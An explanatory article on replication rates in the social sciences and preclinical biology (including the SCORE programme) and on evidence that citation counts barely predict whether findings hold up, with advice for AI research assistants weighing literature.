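# What AI research assistants should learn about highly cited but unreliable findings

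## What makes a published finding reliable, and how many findings are?

An AI research assistant uses a language model to find, rank and summarise scientific literature. If a user asks whether exercise helps memory, or whether a compound slows tumours in mice, it replies with a few sentences and some references. The reply may draw on what the model learned in training, on documents it looks up when asked (retrieval), or on both. Either way, the assistant has to give some papers more weight than others, because papers contradict each other, many report results that nobody has checked, and some report results that later work has overturned.

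Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that scientists put out more than ten million studies and other publications a year. Repeating even one study is slow and takes a team, a budget and usually new data. Instead of repeating studies, readers, human or machine, therefore rely on signals, which are observable features of a paper or claim that they use to judge whether the claim is reliable. A paper's citation count is the number of later works that cite it for any reason, including to refute it. A journal's impact factor, often used as a measure of prestige, is the average number of recent citations per paper in that journal. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper because of error, misconduct or another serious problem.

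The starting point for judging a published claim, before looking at any signs specific to it, is the base rate, the share of comparable claims that hold up when retested. In the fields with the best data, that share is roughly half. If it were nine in ten, an assistant could repeat what it reads and seldom mislead anyone.

### One small study, checked three ways

A claim is one specific empirical statement in a paper, not the paper as a whole. In an invented example, a psychologist wants to know whether a short walk helps people learn. She recruits 80 students, sends 40 on a ten-minute walk while the other 40 sit in a room, then gives everyone 20 words to memorise. The walkers recall 14.0 words on average and the sitters 12.5. Her paper claims that a ten-minute walk improves recall.

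The effect size is how large a measured difference or association is, here 1.5 words. To compare studies that measure different things, researchers convert effect sizes to a common scale. If scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 words, the walkers' advantage is half a standard deviation, or a Cohen's d of 0.5. The same result is about 0.25 when expressed as a correlation coefficient, r, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

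The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if walking had no effect. In the example it is about 0.03, which is below the 0.05 threshold most researchers use for statistical significance. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the claim is false.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study of 80 students has power of about 60% if a walk really adds 1.5 words, but only about 14% if it adds 0.6 words. Only a difference of about 1.3 words or more reaches significance in a study this size. So if the true effect is 0.6 words, a psychologist who gets a significant result in the right direction will report more than double the true effect, even if she is honest.

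Now suppose other people check her claim.

- **Reproducibility** is whether the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. A second analyst opens her spreadsheet, runs the same test and looks for the same 1.5 words and the same p-value. Typing errors, missing rows or an undocumented step can spoil the match.
- **Robustness** is whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. An analyst might leave out students who already knew some of the words, or adjust for school grades. If the advantage disappears once grades enter the calculation, the finding hangs on one analytical choice.
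- **Replicability** is whether the same question, tested on new data, gives a similar result. A different laboratory recruits its own students and sends half of them for a walk.

A result can pass one check and fail another. Everyone who reanalyzes the psychologist's spreadsheet may get 1.5 words, while the next 80 students show no effect because the difference in the original sample was due to chance.

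Researchers don't always follow these definitions. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) adopts them but concedes that the wider vocabulary is "kind of a mess". The Center, a US nonprofit that coordinates large replication efforts, had itself run "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data and so tested replicability. An assistant that classifies studies by the word in their titles will therefore mix up different kinds of evidence. The term "replication" also covers both direct replications, which keep the original design and analysis and change only the sample, and conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis.

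### Replication projects from 2015 to 2021

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the first large estimate of how many psychology findings replicate. Teams repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. They chose from a small pool of articles at a time, which limited their freedom to pick easy targets, and by default they repeated the last experiment in each article. They asked the original authors for materials and for comments on the plan. Of the 97 original studies with positive results, 35 (36%) replicated, meaning that the repeat found a significant result in the original direction. The average effect size fell from an r of 0.40 to 0.20. About half of the cognitive psychology studies replicated, compared with about a quarter of the social psychology studies.

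The famous 36% figure is probably too low an estimate of how many of the effects were real. On average, the replications had 92% power to detect effects of the size originally reported. But original estimates tend to be inflated, and a study with 92% power to detect one effect has only about 39% power to detect an effect half that size. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, several of whom have led replication projects, make the same criticism of the psychology project and the economics project that followed it in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026).

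That economics project, which Camerer and colleagues published in 2016, repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 of them (61%) replicated. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues reported on 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, this time with much larger samples, and 13 (62%) replicated. Both projects covered so few studies that one more failure or success would have moved either rate by about five percentage points.

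Researchers next tried to repeat 193 cancer biology experiments from 53 high-impact papers, but completed only 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles. The team could find public data for computing effect sizes and planning the sample for only 4 of the 193 experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The 50 experiments contained 158 separate effects. The team could apply five yes-or-no criteria to 112 of them, and counted a replication as successful if it met at least three. By that rule, 46% succeeded. The success rate was 40% for positive effects (39 of 97) and 80% for null effects (12 of 15), where the original paper had reported no relationship. The median positive effect was 85%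 smaller in the replications.

Holzmeister and colleagues put the replication rate across replication projects at roughly 50%, with replication effects about half as large as the originals. The rate varies widely between projects. Errington and colleagues cite a tally of 307 psychology replications, including studies that many laboratories ran jointly, in which 64% succeeded.

### The SCORE programme

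Most of these projects stayed inside one discipline and repeated a few dozen studies. SCORE, short for Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence, was an attempt at something broader. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for it, and its starting point was close to the problem of a research assistant. Adam Russell, then a programme manager at the agency, wanted a quick way to judge new papers, and Zimmer describes the idea as a kind of credit score that AI systems might produce. Anyone who wants to test such a system needs to know which claims actually hold up, and finding that out became a large part of the work. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. The main results appeared in April 2026. (Human forecasters predicted replications reasonably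 well; the automated systems did not do so consistently.)

The researchers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, spread evenly from 2009 to 2018. The fields included criminology, education, finance, management and health. From each paper they extracted at least one claim that rested on a statistical test with a positive result.

The main report on the replication part is Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Of the 3,900 papers, 1,500 were eligible. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164, which contained 274 claims. Each team wrote a plan, which independent reviewers and, if one agreed, an original author criticised. The team then registered the plan publicly before doing the research. Some teams collected new data, while others found existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as a different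 survey. The median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%.

Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning the result was significant and showed the original pattern. Another 40.4% gave no significant effect, and 9.7% gave a significant effect with an opposing pattern. Counting each claim separately, 151 of 274 replicated, or 55.1%. The rate per claim is higher because papers with many claims did somewhat better than papers with one.

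The median effect size (r) fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In the invented walking study, which also has an r of about 0.25, the same drop would reduce a reported advantage of 1.5 words to about 0.6. The replication effect was smaller than the original in four papers out of five. An assistant that quotes the original effect size without comment will therefore usually overstate the effect, even when the direction is right.

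No discipline stood out. Economics had the lowest rate (42.5% of 24 papers) and education the highest (63.1% of 13), but with so few papers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Psychology, which has received most of the public criticism, had a rate of 49.0% across 58 papers. Rates were similar whether a team gathered new data (47.8%) or used existing data (51.4%).

#### Reproducibility

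The same analysis of the same data should nearly always give the same answer, but checking this requires the data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data from 600 SCORE papers, first searching online and then writing to the authors. They obtained it for 144 (24.0%). For 38 others, they found the underlying sources, such as public records, from which they could try to rebuild the dataset.

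They then assessed 143 papers. The reanalysis matched the reported statistics precisely in 53.6% of them and at least approximately in 73.5%, with effects within 15% of the reported ones and p-values within 0.05. For the walking study, an approximate match would allow an effect of about 1.3 to 1.7 words. The Center for Open Science reports that 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when both data and analysis code were available, compared with 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

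If every paper without data counts as a failure, only 17.5% of the 600 reproduced. That is a fair estimate of how often an outsider can verify a result, but a poor estimate of how often the result is accurate, because missing data leaves the reader uncertain, as Miske and colleagues put it, without making the finding wrong. A mismatch doesn't prove an error in the paper either, since the second analyst may have made a mistake or guessed wrongly at a step the paper left out.

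#### Robustness

In the robustness study led by Aczel and colleagues, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 papers, answering the same question in the way they thought best. According to the Center for Open Science, 34% of these reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect in units of Cohen's d, and 57% came within 0.2. Applied to the walking study, this means that about a third of analysts would get between 1.35 and 1.65 words, and a little over half would get between 0.9 and 2.1.

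The analysts' conclusions agreed more than their numerical results did. In 74% of reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. In 24%, the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive one, and in 2%, the opposite effect. Experienced researchers with strong statistical backgrounds diverged just as often, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, so inexperience does not explain the disagreement. Findings from observational studies, where researchers record what happens without assigning people to groups, were less robust than findings from experiments.

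Multiplying the three sets of results together would not give a valid overall chance that a finding holds up, because the checks covered different subsets of papers and the measures were only weakly related to one another across SCORE. If a paper's code runs and returns the printed numbers, an assistant has useful evidence that the paper reported its analysis accurately, but rather little evidence about what new participants would do.

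### Thirteen ways to count a success

The rate of 49.3% depends on how replication is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. To understand these definitions, it helps to know that a 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit a study's data reasonably well, and a Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

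| Criterion | What counts as a success | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Original and replication data together give a significant effect with the original pattern | 75% |
| Small telescopes | The replication does not rule out an effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The combined data give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% |
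| Prediction interval | The replication estimate is within the range one would expect, given sampling error in both studies | 51% |
| Subjective interpretation | The replication team or a coordinator considers the finding replicated | 51% |
| Replication Bayes factor | The replication data favour an effect like the original over no effect | 50% |
| Significance and pattern | The replication has p below 0.05 and the original pattern | 49% |
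| Sceptical p-value | The replication overcomes a prior doubt just strong enough to cancel the original result | 49% |
| Correspondence test | The two effect sizes are equivalent or differ trivially | 45% |
| Sum of p-values | The two one-sided p-values add up to less than 0.035 | 42% |
| Original interval | The replication estimate lies inside the original study's confidence interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | The replication data alone favour an effect by more than ten to one | 35% |
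| Replication interval | The original estimate lies inside the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

Part of the spread arises because some criteria suit only certain statistical methods and so cover fewer papers. The correspondence test gave a usable answer for 108 papers, while significance covered all 164. Most of the spread comes from differences in how the criteria define success. Meta-analysis is generous because it adds the original data back in, and every original result was positive. The interval criteria are oddly strict, because a replication can fail them by finding a *larger* effect than the original.

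A single replication can succeed by some criteria and fail by others. Suppose another laboratory repeats the walking study with 1,000 students and finds an advantage of 0.6 words. The p-value is about 0.002, so the claim replicates under both the significance rule and meta-analysis. But the new confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 words and excludes the original 1.5, so the claim fails under the replication interval. It also fails under small telescopes, because the original study had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of about one word, and the new data rule out an effect that large.

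Which verdict is right depends on the question. The replication supports the claim that walking helps at all, but a gain of 1.5 words is a weak reason for a school to rearrange its timetable. An assistant should give the criterion and the new effect size along with the verdict, because the school can't make its decision from "this finding replicated" alone.

### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is evidence against a claim, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on the replication's power and on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Holzmeister and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by Dreber and colleagues, based on the psychology project, that a successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%.

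Bayes' rule shows where numbers like these come from. Call the prior probability π. A true claim fails to replicate with probability 1 − power. A false claim fails with probability 0.975, since only 2.5% of tests of a nonexistent effect come out significant in the predicted direction. So:

P(true, given a failure) = π × (1 − power) ÷ [π × (1 − power) + (1 − π) × 0.975]

If a claim starts with a 56% chance of being true (π = 0.56) and a replication with 95% power fails, that chance falls to 0.028 ÷ (0.028 + 0.429), or about 6%. But if the true effect is half the size of the reported one, the replication's power is only about 44%, and the same failure lowers the chance to only about 42%. The drop is smaller because replications with low power often miss real effects, which are false negatives.

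This also applies to SCORE. Its median power of 99.6% is for detecting effects as large as the originals. A study with that much power for the full effect has about 64% power to detect one half as large, and the median replication effect was less than half of the median original. Some of the 40.4% of papers with no significant effect in the replication are therefore likely to contain real but small effects, so it would be wrong to treat them all as false findings.

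A replication may also fail because conditions have changed, since no replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team that repeats it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on a theory of what mattered about Obama. If the theory is wrong, the replication tests something else. Some of the significant opposing patterns, found in 9.7% of papers, probably reflect real differences between the two studies, because tests of nonexistent effects would produce such patterns only about 2.5% of the time by chance. Defenders of a failed finding can always appeal to some such difference, but the appeal is convincing only when they can name the difference and test it.

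Replications also tend to find smaller effects because of regression to the mean. Results selected for being large tend to shrink on a second measurement, because part of what made them large was luck. Replication projects choose positive results, so some decline would occur even if every claim were true. In the walking study, with 80 students and a true effect of 0.6 words, no result below about 1.3 words would be significant, so almost any replication of a significant result would look like a decline. Authors and journals had done most of this selecting before SCORE began. When SCORE's researchers extracted all the main results, positive or not, from a subsample of 200 papers, about 90% of the 3,066 results were significant.

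The cause of the shrinkage hardly changes the advice for a research assistant, because the original figure was too high whether the effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10 through luck, selective reporting or low power. A failed replication also doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong. Errington and colleagues list false positives, overgeneral claims and poorly understood methods among the possible causes, and note that all of them can occur in rigorous work.

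Successful replications also have limits, because a direct replication repeats any bias in the original design. If the walkers had chatted with a friendly experimenter while the sitters waited alone, company might explain the walkers' better recall, and a laboratory that copied the procedure would copy the flaw. Because most large projects rely on direct replications, Holzmeister and colleagues suspect that even the smaller effects found in replications may be somewhat too large.

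### How far the figures carry over to other fields

SCORE's rates describe only quantitative papers with positive results in fairly prominent social science journals. The teams completed only the replications that time, money and available expertise allowed, and nobody knows whether the more expensive studies would have replicated at a higher or lower rate.

Most of the evidence comes from the social sciences. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) examined 49 papers on large-scale projects of this kind, of which 67% concerned the social sciences, 20% the health and life sciences and 12% the physical sciences.

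The next-best data come from preclinical biomedicine, meaning laboratory and animal research that precedes trials in people, and they are no more encouraging. Besides the cancer project's 40% success rate for positive effects, Errington and colleagues mention a spinal cord injury programme in which 2 of 12 replications clearly succeeded, and reports from the drug companies Bayer and Amgen with success rates of 25% and 11%. The company figures deserve less weight than their fame suggests, because neither firm released enough detail to show what it had tried or why it failed. The cancer project's evidence is also incomplete, since it finished about a quarter of the planned experiments and the ones it could not finish may differ from the rest.

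How good a given replication rate is depends on the kind of research and how its findings will be used. A field that tests unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and an occasional large discovery, and Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best replication rate for such work. False findings are less tolerable when a claim is about to become a policy or a treatment. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks hypotheses for clinical testing. The project's results suggest that the machine passes many findings that do not reproduce, but they argue that judging it also requires knowing how it handles real effects, including those it wrongly rejects.

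An assistant can reasonably start by assuming that about half of positive claims in the social and behavioural sciences are reliable. For preclinical cancer biology, it can assume a similar or slightly lower share, but with much less confidence. Chemistry and astronomy have almost no measured base rate, so applying psychology's 49% to them would be a guess.

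## Are highly cited findings more likely to hold up?

If about half of positive claims hold up, readers need a way to tell which ones are likely to, and the citation count is the easiest signal to get. Scholarly search engines show it beside the title, and an assistant can rank thousands of papers by it without opening them.

There is a decent argument that highly cited findings are more likely to hold up. Most people who cite a paper are specialists. If a thousand later papers cite a finding, many specialists have looked at it, some have tried to build on it, and a serious flaw would probably have come out. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) compare this idea to the wisdom of crowds and note that universities act on it when they weigh citations in hiring and promotion. If the argument is right, highly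 cited findings should replicate more often than rarely cited ones.

The argument assumes that citing authors read the paper closely, rely on it in their own work, and stop citing it if it proves unreliable, but authors can cite a paper without doing any of this. They copy references from each other's lists, cite a famous paper in the first paragraph to show that a topic matters, and cite work they think is wrong. Dougherty and Horne mention other influences on citations that are unrelated to accuracy, such as title length, a colon or hyphen in the title, the size of the author's social network, and whether the topic is fashionable. Surprising results are a bigger worry, because they may be both more cited and less reliable. They attract readers, and they are surprising because earlier evidence made them seem unlikely.

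Citations are a measure of interest, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) treats them as one. They are distributed very unevenly. In that analysis, nearly 40% of the psychology articles had five or fewer citations after three years, and only 1.3% had more than 50.

### Failed papers with more citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested the idea on 80 papers from three of the replication projects described above. They used all 18 papers from the economics project, all 21 from the *Nature* and *Science* project, and the 41 of 100 from the psychology project for which researchers had run a prediction market, where experts bet on whether each study would replicate. Half of the 80 papers had failed to replicate.

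By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more Google Scholar citations than the papers that replicated (p = 0.001), or about 16 more a year. That is a large difference for these journals. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, papers usually get roughly 40 citations a year in *Nature* or *Science*, 6 to 10 in the economics journals and 3 to 6 in the psychology journals. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, at 300 citations according to *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* in the Swiss research magazine Horizons.

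On two finer measures, less reliable papers also had more citations. Papers whose replication effect matched the original had about 85 fewer citations than papers whose replication effect was zero, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Papers that the experts had bet against had more citations too. The papers that cited failed studies were not obviously worse than those that cited successful ones, as they went on to collect 25.6 citations each, against 23.7.

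One might hope that many of the later citations were warnings. To find out, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took about 2,500 papers that cited a failed study after the replication project had reported its results, and read how each of them used it. They could classify 83% of these, and only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure or mentioned mixed evidence. (Researchers do seem to cite failed work a little less: Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimate an average decline of 14%.)

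An assistant that checks a claim by sampling the papers that cite it will often miss a failed replication. If each later citation has a 12% chance of mentioning the failure, five randomly chosen ones will all omit it about 53% of the time, and ten will about 28% of the time. Searching specifically for replications works better than reading a handful of citing papers.

### Do interesting results face a lower bar?

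Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence for exciting results, which are later cited more often.

An invented example shows how this could create the pattern. A journal receives 400 papers, 100 each that are exciting and sound, exciting and shaky, dull and sound, and dull and shaky, so excitement is unrelated to soundness among the submissions. The editors accept all of the exciting sound papers, half of the exciting shaky ones, half of the dull sound ones and a tenth of the dull shaky ones. Among the published papers, 100 of 150 exciting ones are sound (67%), compared with 50 of 60 dull ones (83%). If readers then cite the exciting papers more, the highly cited papers will be less reliable.

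The main evidence for this account is that experts could tell which studies were doubtful. Market prices predicted replication even after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy adjusted for the original study's statistical power, so reviewers with similar expertise presumably had the same doubts. The account also fits what the neurogeneticist Björn Brembs recalls in The Wire Science's *Papers That Scientists Could Not Replicate Were Cited More, Study Says*, that *Nature*'s 2015 instructions to reviewers ranked reliability last among their priorities.

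The pattern could also arise without lenient reviewers. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's (2024) blog post about the study pointed out that extreme or counterintuitive results are more likely to be flukes and also get more attention. Even if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper, the exciting papers they accepted would still contain more errors. To prevent this, they would have to be stricter with surprising claims.

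Serra-Garcia and Gneezy can't separate these explanations, and they say their results are not evidence about causes. They had no data on rejected papers, and they inferred how interesting a paper was from its citations rather than measuring it directly. Whichever explanation is right, the surprise that makes a finding worth mentioning to a user also gives a research assistant a reason to look for a second study.

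### How solid is the gap?

The gap is based on only 40 papers in each group, and citation counts are extremely lopsided. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) found a mean of 438 citations in the shared data and a variance of 504,639, or a standard deviation of about 710. A single paper with 4,000 extra citations would raise its group's average by 100. Raff also objects to the use of a Poisson regression because it assumes that the variance equals the mean. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which weakens this objection because they allow for extra spread. They also got similar results from 36 versions of the regression. However, the sample is still small, and the average still depends heavily on a few famous papers.

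The three projects also don't clearly agree. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant difference between them, but one project had only 18 papers and another had 21, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. They acknowledge that the citation gap is small and not significant within the psychology project alone. They also mention an earlier analysis that pooled the replication projects without any adjustment and found that papers with higher replication p-values, meaning weaker evidence in the replication, tended to have slightly fewer citations.

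When Raff tried to repeat the study, he found 139 records in the shared data instead of 80 and could not work out which to drop. The 139 are probably 18 economics papers, 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science* and all 100 psychology studies. If so, Raff's reanalysis gives much more weight to psychology, where the gap is smallest. He ran six simple regressions, changing the type of model, the source of the citation counts and whether to add some medical replications. None of them showed more citations for failed papers, and some showed fewer. These models explained almost none of the variation, so Raff built a more careful one that estimated each field separately and followed citations over ten years. It showed no link in economics, psychology or the social science papers. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that their result was much the same when they added nearly all of the psychology studies.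 The disagreement between the two analyses therefore depends partly on modelling choices, which is a reason for an assistant to be wary of stating the finding as fact.

Each project usually decided whether a paper had "failed" by repeating one of its results, and the economics team always took the first one, even if it wasn't the main point. In Gelman's post, he and Carol Ting, the reader who wrote to him, both object to labelling a paper by whether one replication crossed a significance threshold. Their objection is reasonable, because Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* that, for a barely significant result in experimental economics, a failed replication of the same size raises the probability of a near-zero effect only from 16% to 21%. Still, random mislabelling usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect and rarely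 creates one, so it gives little reason to dismiss the gap.

The study is good evidence that citations did not protect readers from these 40 failed findings, but much weaker evidence that citations are generally a sign of unreliability.

### From "153 more" to "153 times more"

The press release and news coverage greatly exaggerated this modest result. *A New Replication Crisis*, the release from UC San Diego, where both researchers work, opened with the claim that papers that cannot be replicated are "cited 153 times more". It also reported the 300 extra citations in *Nature* and *Science* as "300 times more". Lab Manager's *Research That Is Less Likely to Be True Is Cited More* reprinted the release, and The Wire Science reported "153-times more" citations in total and "16-times more" every year.

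Gelman pointed out that the 153 is a difference, not a ratio. If the mean is about 438 citations and half of the papers failed, then failed papers averaged roughly 515 citations, about 1.4 times the 360 for successful ones. This is approximate because the mean comes from Raff's 139 records. A ratio of 153 would put the failed papers' average at about 55,000 citations.

Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate 'get more citations'* correctly gave the overall gap as 16 citations a year, but it mistook the impact factors of *Nature* and *Science* for the gap in those journals, which it reported as 38 to 44 citations a year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had quoted the impact factors for comparison. Big Think correctly reported both main figures, 16 more citations a year and 153 more over time.

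The error started in the original paper, so checking the paper would not have been enough to avoid it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less, on average", and that failed papers are cited "almost 16 times more per year". Only the context shows that the 16 is a number of citations, because they go on to compare it with how many citations a typical paper in each journal receives in a year. An assistant that copies their wording will repeat the mistake and have a peer-reviewed source for it. An assistant that checks the claim against other web pages may become more confident because several of them agree, even though they copied the same press release.

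### Larger samples in psychology

Dougherty and Horne used a larger set of 190 replication attempts, of which 80 (42%) succeeded. The attempts came from eight collections, including the 2015 psychology project and several studies that many laboratories ran jointly, and covered papers in 27 journals.

Citation counts were of no practical use for predicting which findings would hold up. Dougherty and Horne used citations as the only predictor, adjusting for year and subfield. A paper with 2.7 times as many citations as another had about 7% higher odds of success, with a plausible range from 13% lower to 32% higher. The Bayes factor favoured no link by about 75 to one. That figure depends on assumptions about the likely size of a link, so their test of prediction is more persuasive. Knowing the citation count did not help the model at all in predicting results for papers left out of the fitting.

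Suppose two papers are comparable except that one has ten times as many citations, and the less cited one has a 50% chance of replicating. Based on these estimates, the best estimate for the more cited paper is 54%, with a range from 42% to 66%. The data are consistent with a modest link in either direction, but the most likely link is close to zero.

Dougherty and Horne also looked at how well researchers had done and reported their statistics in a much larger collection of 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences. Software called statcheck had recalculated the p-values in these articles from the other numbers printed beside them. About 12.6% of the articles contained at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant, and most of these errors made a nonsignificant result look significant. Articles with such an error had slightly more citations than the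 rest (52 against 47 on average), but citations and error rates were unrelated after adjusting for year, subfield and the number of tests in each article. Across almost 300,000 tests, the evidence behind significant results was marginally stronger in papers with ten citations than in papers with more than a thousand.

The same analyses covered impact factors, with mixed results:

- Articles in journals with the lowest impact factors had about 4 errors per 100 tests, and those in the highest had a little under 2. Nearly all of the improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2.
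- The evidence behind significant results was slightly *weaker* in journals with higher impact factors.
- The odds of a successful replication roughly halved each time the impact factor rose 2.7-fold, but the Bayes factor was close to 1, so the data barely favoured either a link or no link.

Dougherty and Horne did not register their analyses in advance, and the 190 replications are not a representative sample of psychology. Statcheck reads only results reported in a standard format in the main text, and it does not distinguish a paper's central test from a minor one. Even with these limitations, a link should have been easy to find in this much data if citations were as good a guide as hiring committees assume.

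Few psychology studies have been retested, so Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine learning model to estimate how likely papers were to replicate. They trained it on the text of papers with known replication results and applied it to 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published over 20 years. A paper's estimated chance of replicating was unrelated to its citation count or the prestige of the author's university. The estimate was higher for papers whose authors had more publications and citations over their careers, and lower for papers that received more media attention.

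The sample is enormous, but the model's scores are only a stand-in for replications. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model and found 37 duplicates among the 388 training entries, plus three papers with contradictory labels. Removing these and adjusting some settings left the accuracy at about 70%, close to the original 68%, so the duplicates did little harm. It is a more serious problem that the scores also tracked writing style. Papers with more nouns got higher scores, and papers with more named entities (such as people and places) got lower ones. Experienced authors may simply write in a way that gets higher scores. In the 2015 psychology project, which used real replications, Dougherty and Horne found that the first author's citations did not predict the outcomes. The finding that a paper's own citations don't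 matter is safer because it agrees with the direct evidence. Still, a model that is wrong about 30% of the time could miss a weak relationship.

### Highly cited treatments

Clinical medicine allows a different kind of test, because promising treatments often attract larger trials later. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 49 studies of treatments or preventive measures, published from 1990 to 2003 and each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 reported that the intervention worked. Ioannidis compared them with other research on the same question that was similar in size, larger, or better designed.

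Later research confirmed 20 of the 45 claims (44%) and contradicted 7 (16%). In another 7, the original effect looked too strong, because later studies found a benefit that was at most half as large, short-lived, or limited to certain settings. Nobody had properly tested the other 11. Of the 34 claims that had been properly tested, 14 (41%) were contradicted or looked too strong.

Highly cited findings can agree with one another and still not hold up, as happened with vitamin E. Two studies that followed a total of about 127,000 people linked the vitamin to a lower risk of heart disease, and a randomised trial of 2,002 patients reported a 47% reduction in heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. Together the three papers had more than 3,400 citations. A larger randomised trial then found no benefit. An assistant that looked for highly cited papers and checked whether they agreed would have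 confidently recommended vitamin E.

To compare refutation rates, Ioannidis matched each highly cited paper with a less cited one of the same design from the same journal and year. The less cited papers had a median of 157 citations. Ten of their 38 positive claims (26%) were contradicted or too strong, compared with 14 of 45 (31%) in the highly cited papers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Highly cited claims may also be tested more, since a topic that interests many people is more likely to get a large trial.

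Study design predicted whether a highly cited finding would hold up far better than its citation count did. Five of the six non-randomised studies failed to hold up, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Among the randomised trials, those that failed to hold up had a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for the others. The two groups had similar citation totals, at 1,427 and 1,542 respectively.

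### Fields where reliable work earns more citations

Raff's study also contains the best evidence that replicable findings are cited more. When he added medical replications to his model, successful replication was associated with more citations in medicine, though still not in the other three fields. Among machine learning papers whose experiments he had tried to repeat himself, the ones he could reproduce had more citations. So did papers whose authors had released their code.

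A plausible reason is that machine learning researchers have often run the methods they cite, either to build on them or to compare them with new ones. If a method doesn't work, they find out within days and pick another. A psychologist who cites a memory study in an introduction doesn't find out this way whether the result holds up. Another possibility is that well-funded groups both document their work carefully and attract attention.

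The result comes from one person, Raff, trying to reproduce papers that he mostly chose out of personal interest. He originally withheld the titles because he feared readers would take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible". Repeating a computing experiment is also a different test from collecting new data on people, so the result is weak evidence about whether citations predict replicability in other fields.

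Cancer biology provides weak evidence in the same direction. Among the studies charted in *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps*, those that fully replicated had more citations in patents and policy documents than those that replicated partly or not at all. The comparison is descriptive and covers few studies, but companies that file patents have a stronger reason than most academics to care whether a result works.

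### How far a citation count should move a reader

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measured citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared average counts, so a few failures with thousands of citations can create a wide gap. Dougherty and Horne used logarithms, which treat going from 10 citations to 100 the same as going from 100 to 1,000, so a few such failures may barely affect the result. The mix of journals also matters. The largest gap came from 21 papers in *Nature* and *Science*, where competition for striking results is most intense, and the gap shrinks when most of the sample comes from psychology journals.

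All of these studies drew mostly on papers in established journals, and replication teams seldom choose a paper that everyone has ignored. The evidence therefore concerns the difference between, say, 100 citations and 1,000. It can't show whether a paper with no citations after ten years is as reliable as one with 100.

Within that range, a citation count should barely change a reader's estimate of whether a claim in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate. An assistant that starts at 50% should stay within a few points of that whether the paper has 80 citations or 8,000. It also shouldn't lower its estimate for highly cited papers, because the negative link between citations and replication in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data disappears in larger samples. In machine learning, a small upward adjustment for highly cited papers is reasonable, but Raff's data are too limited to estimate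 its size.

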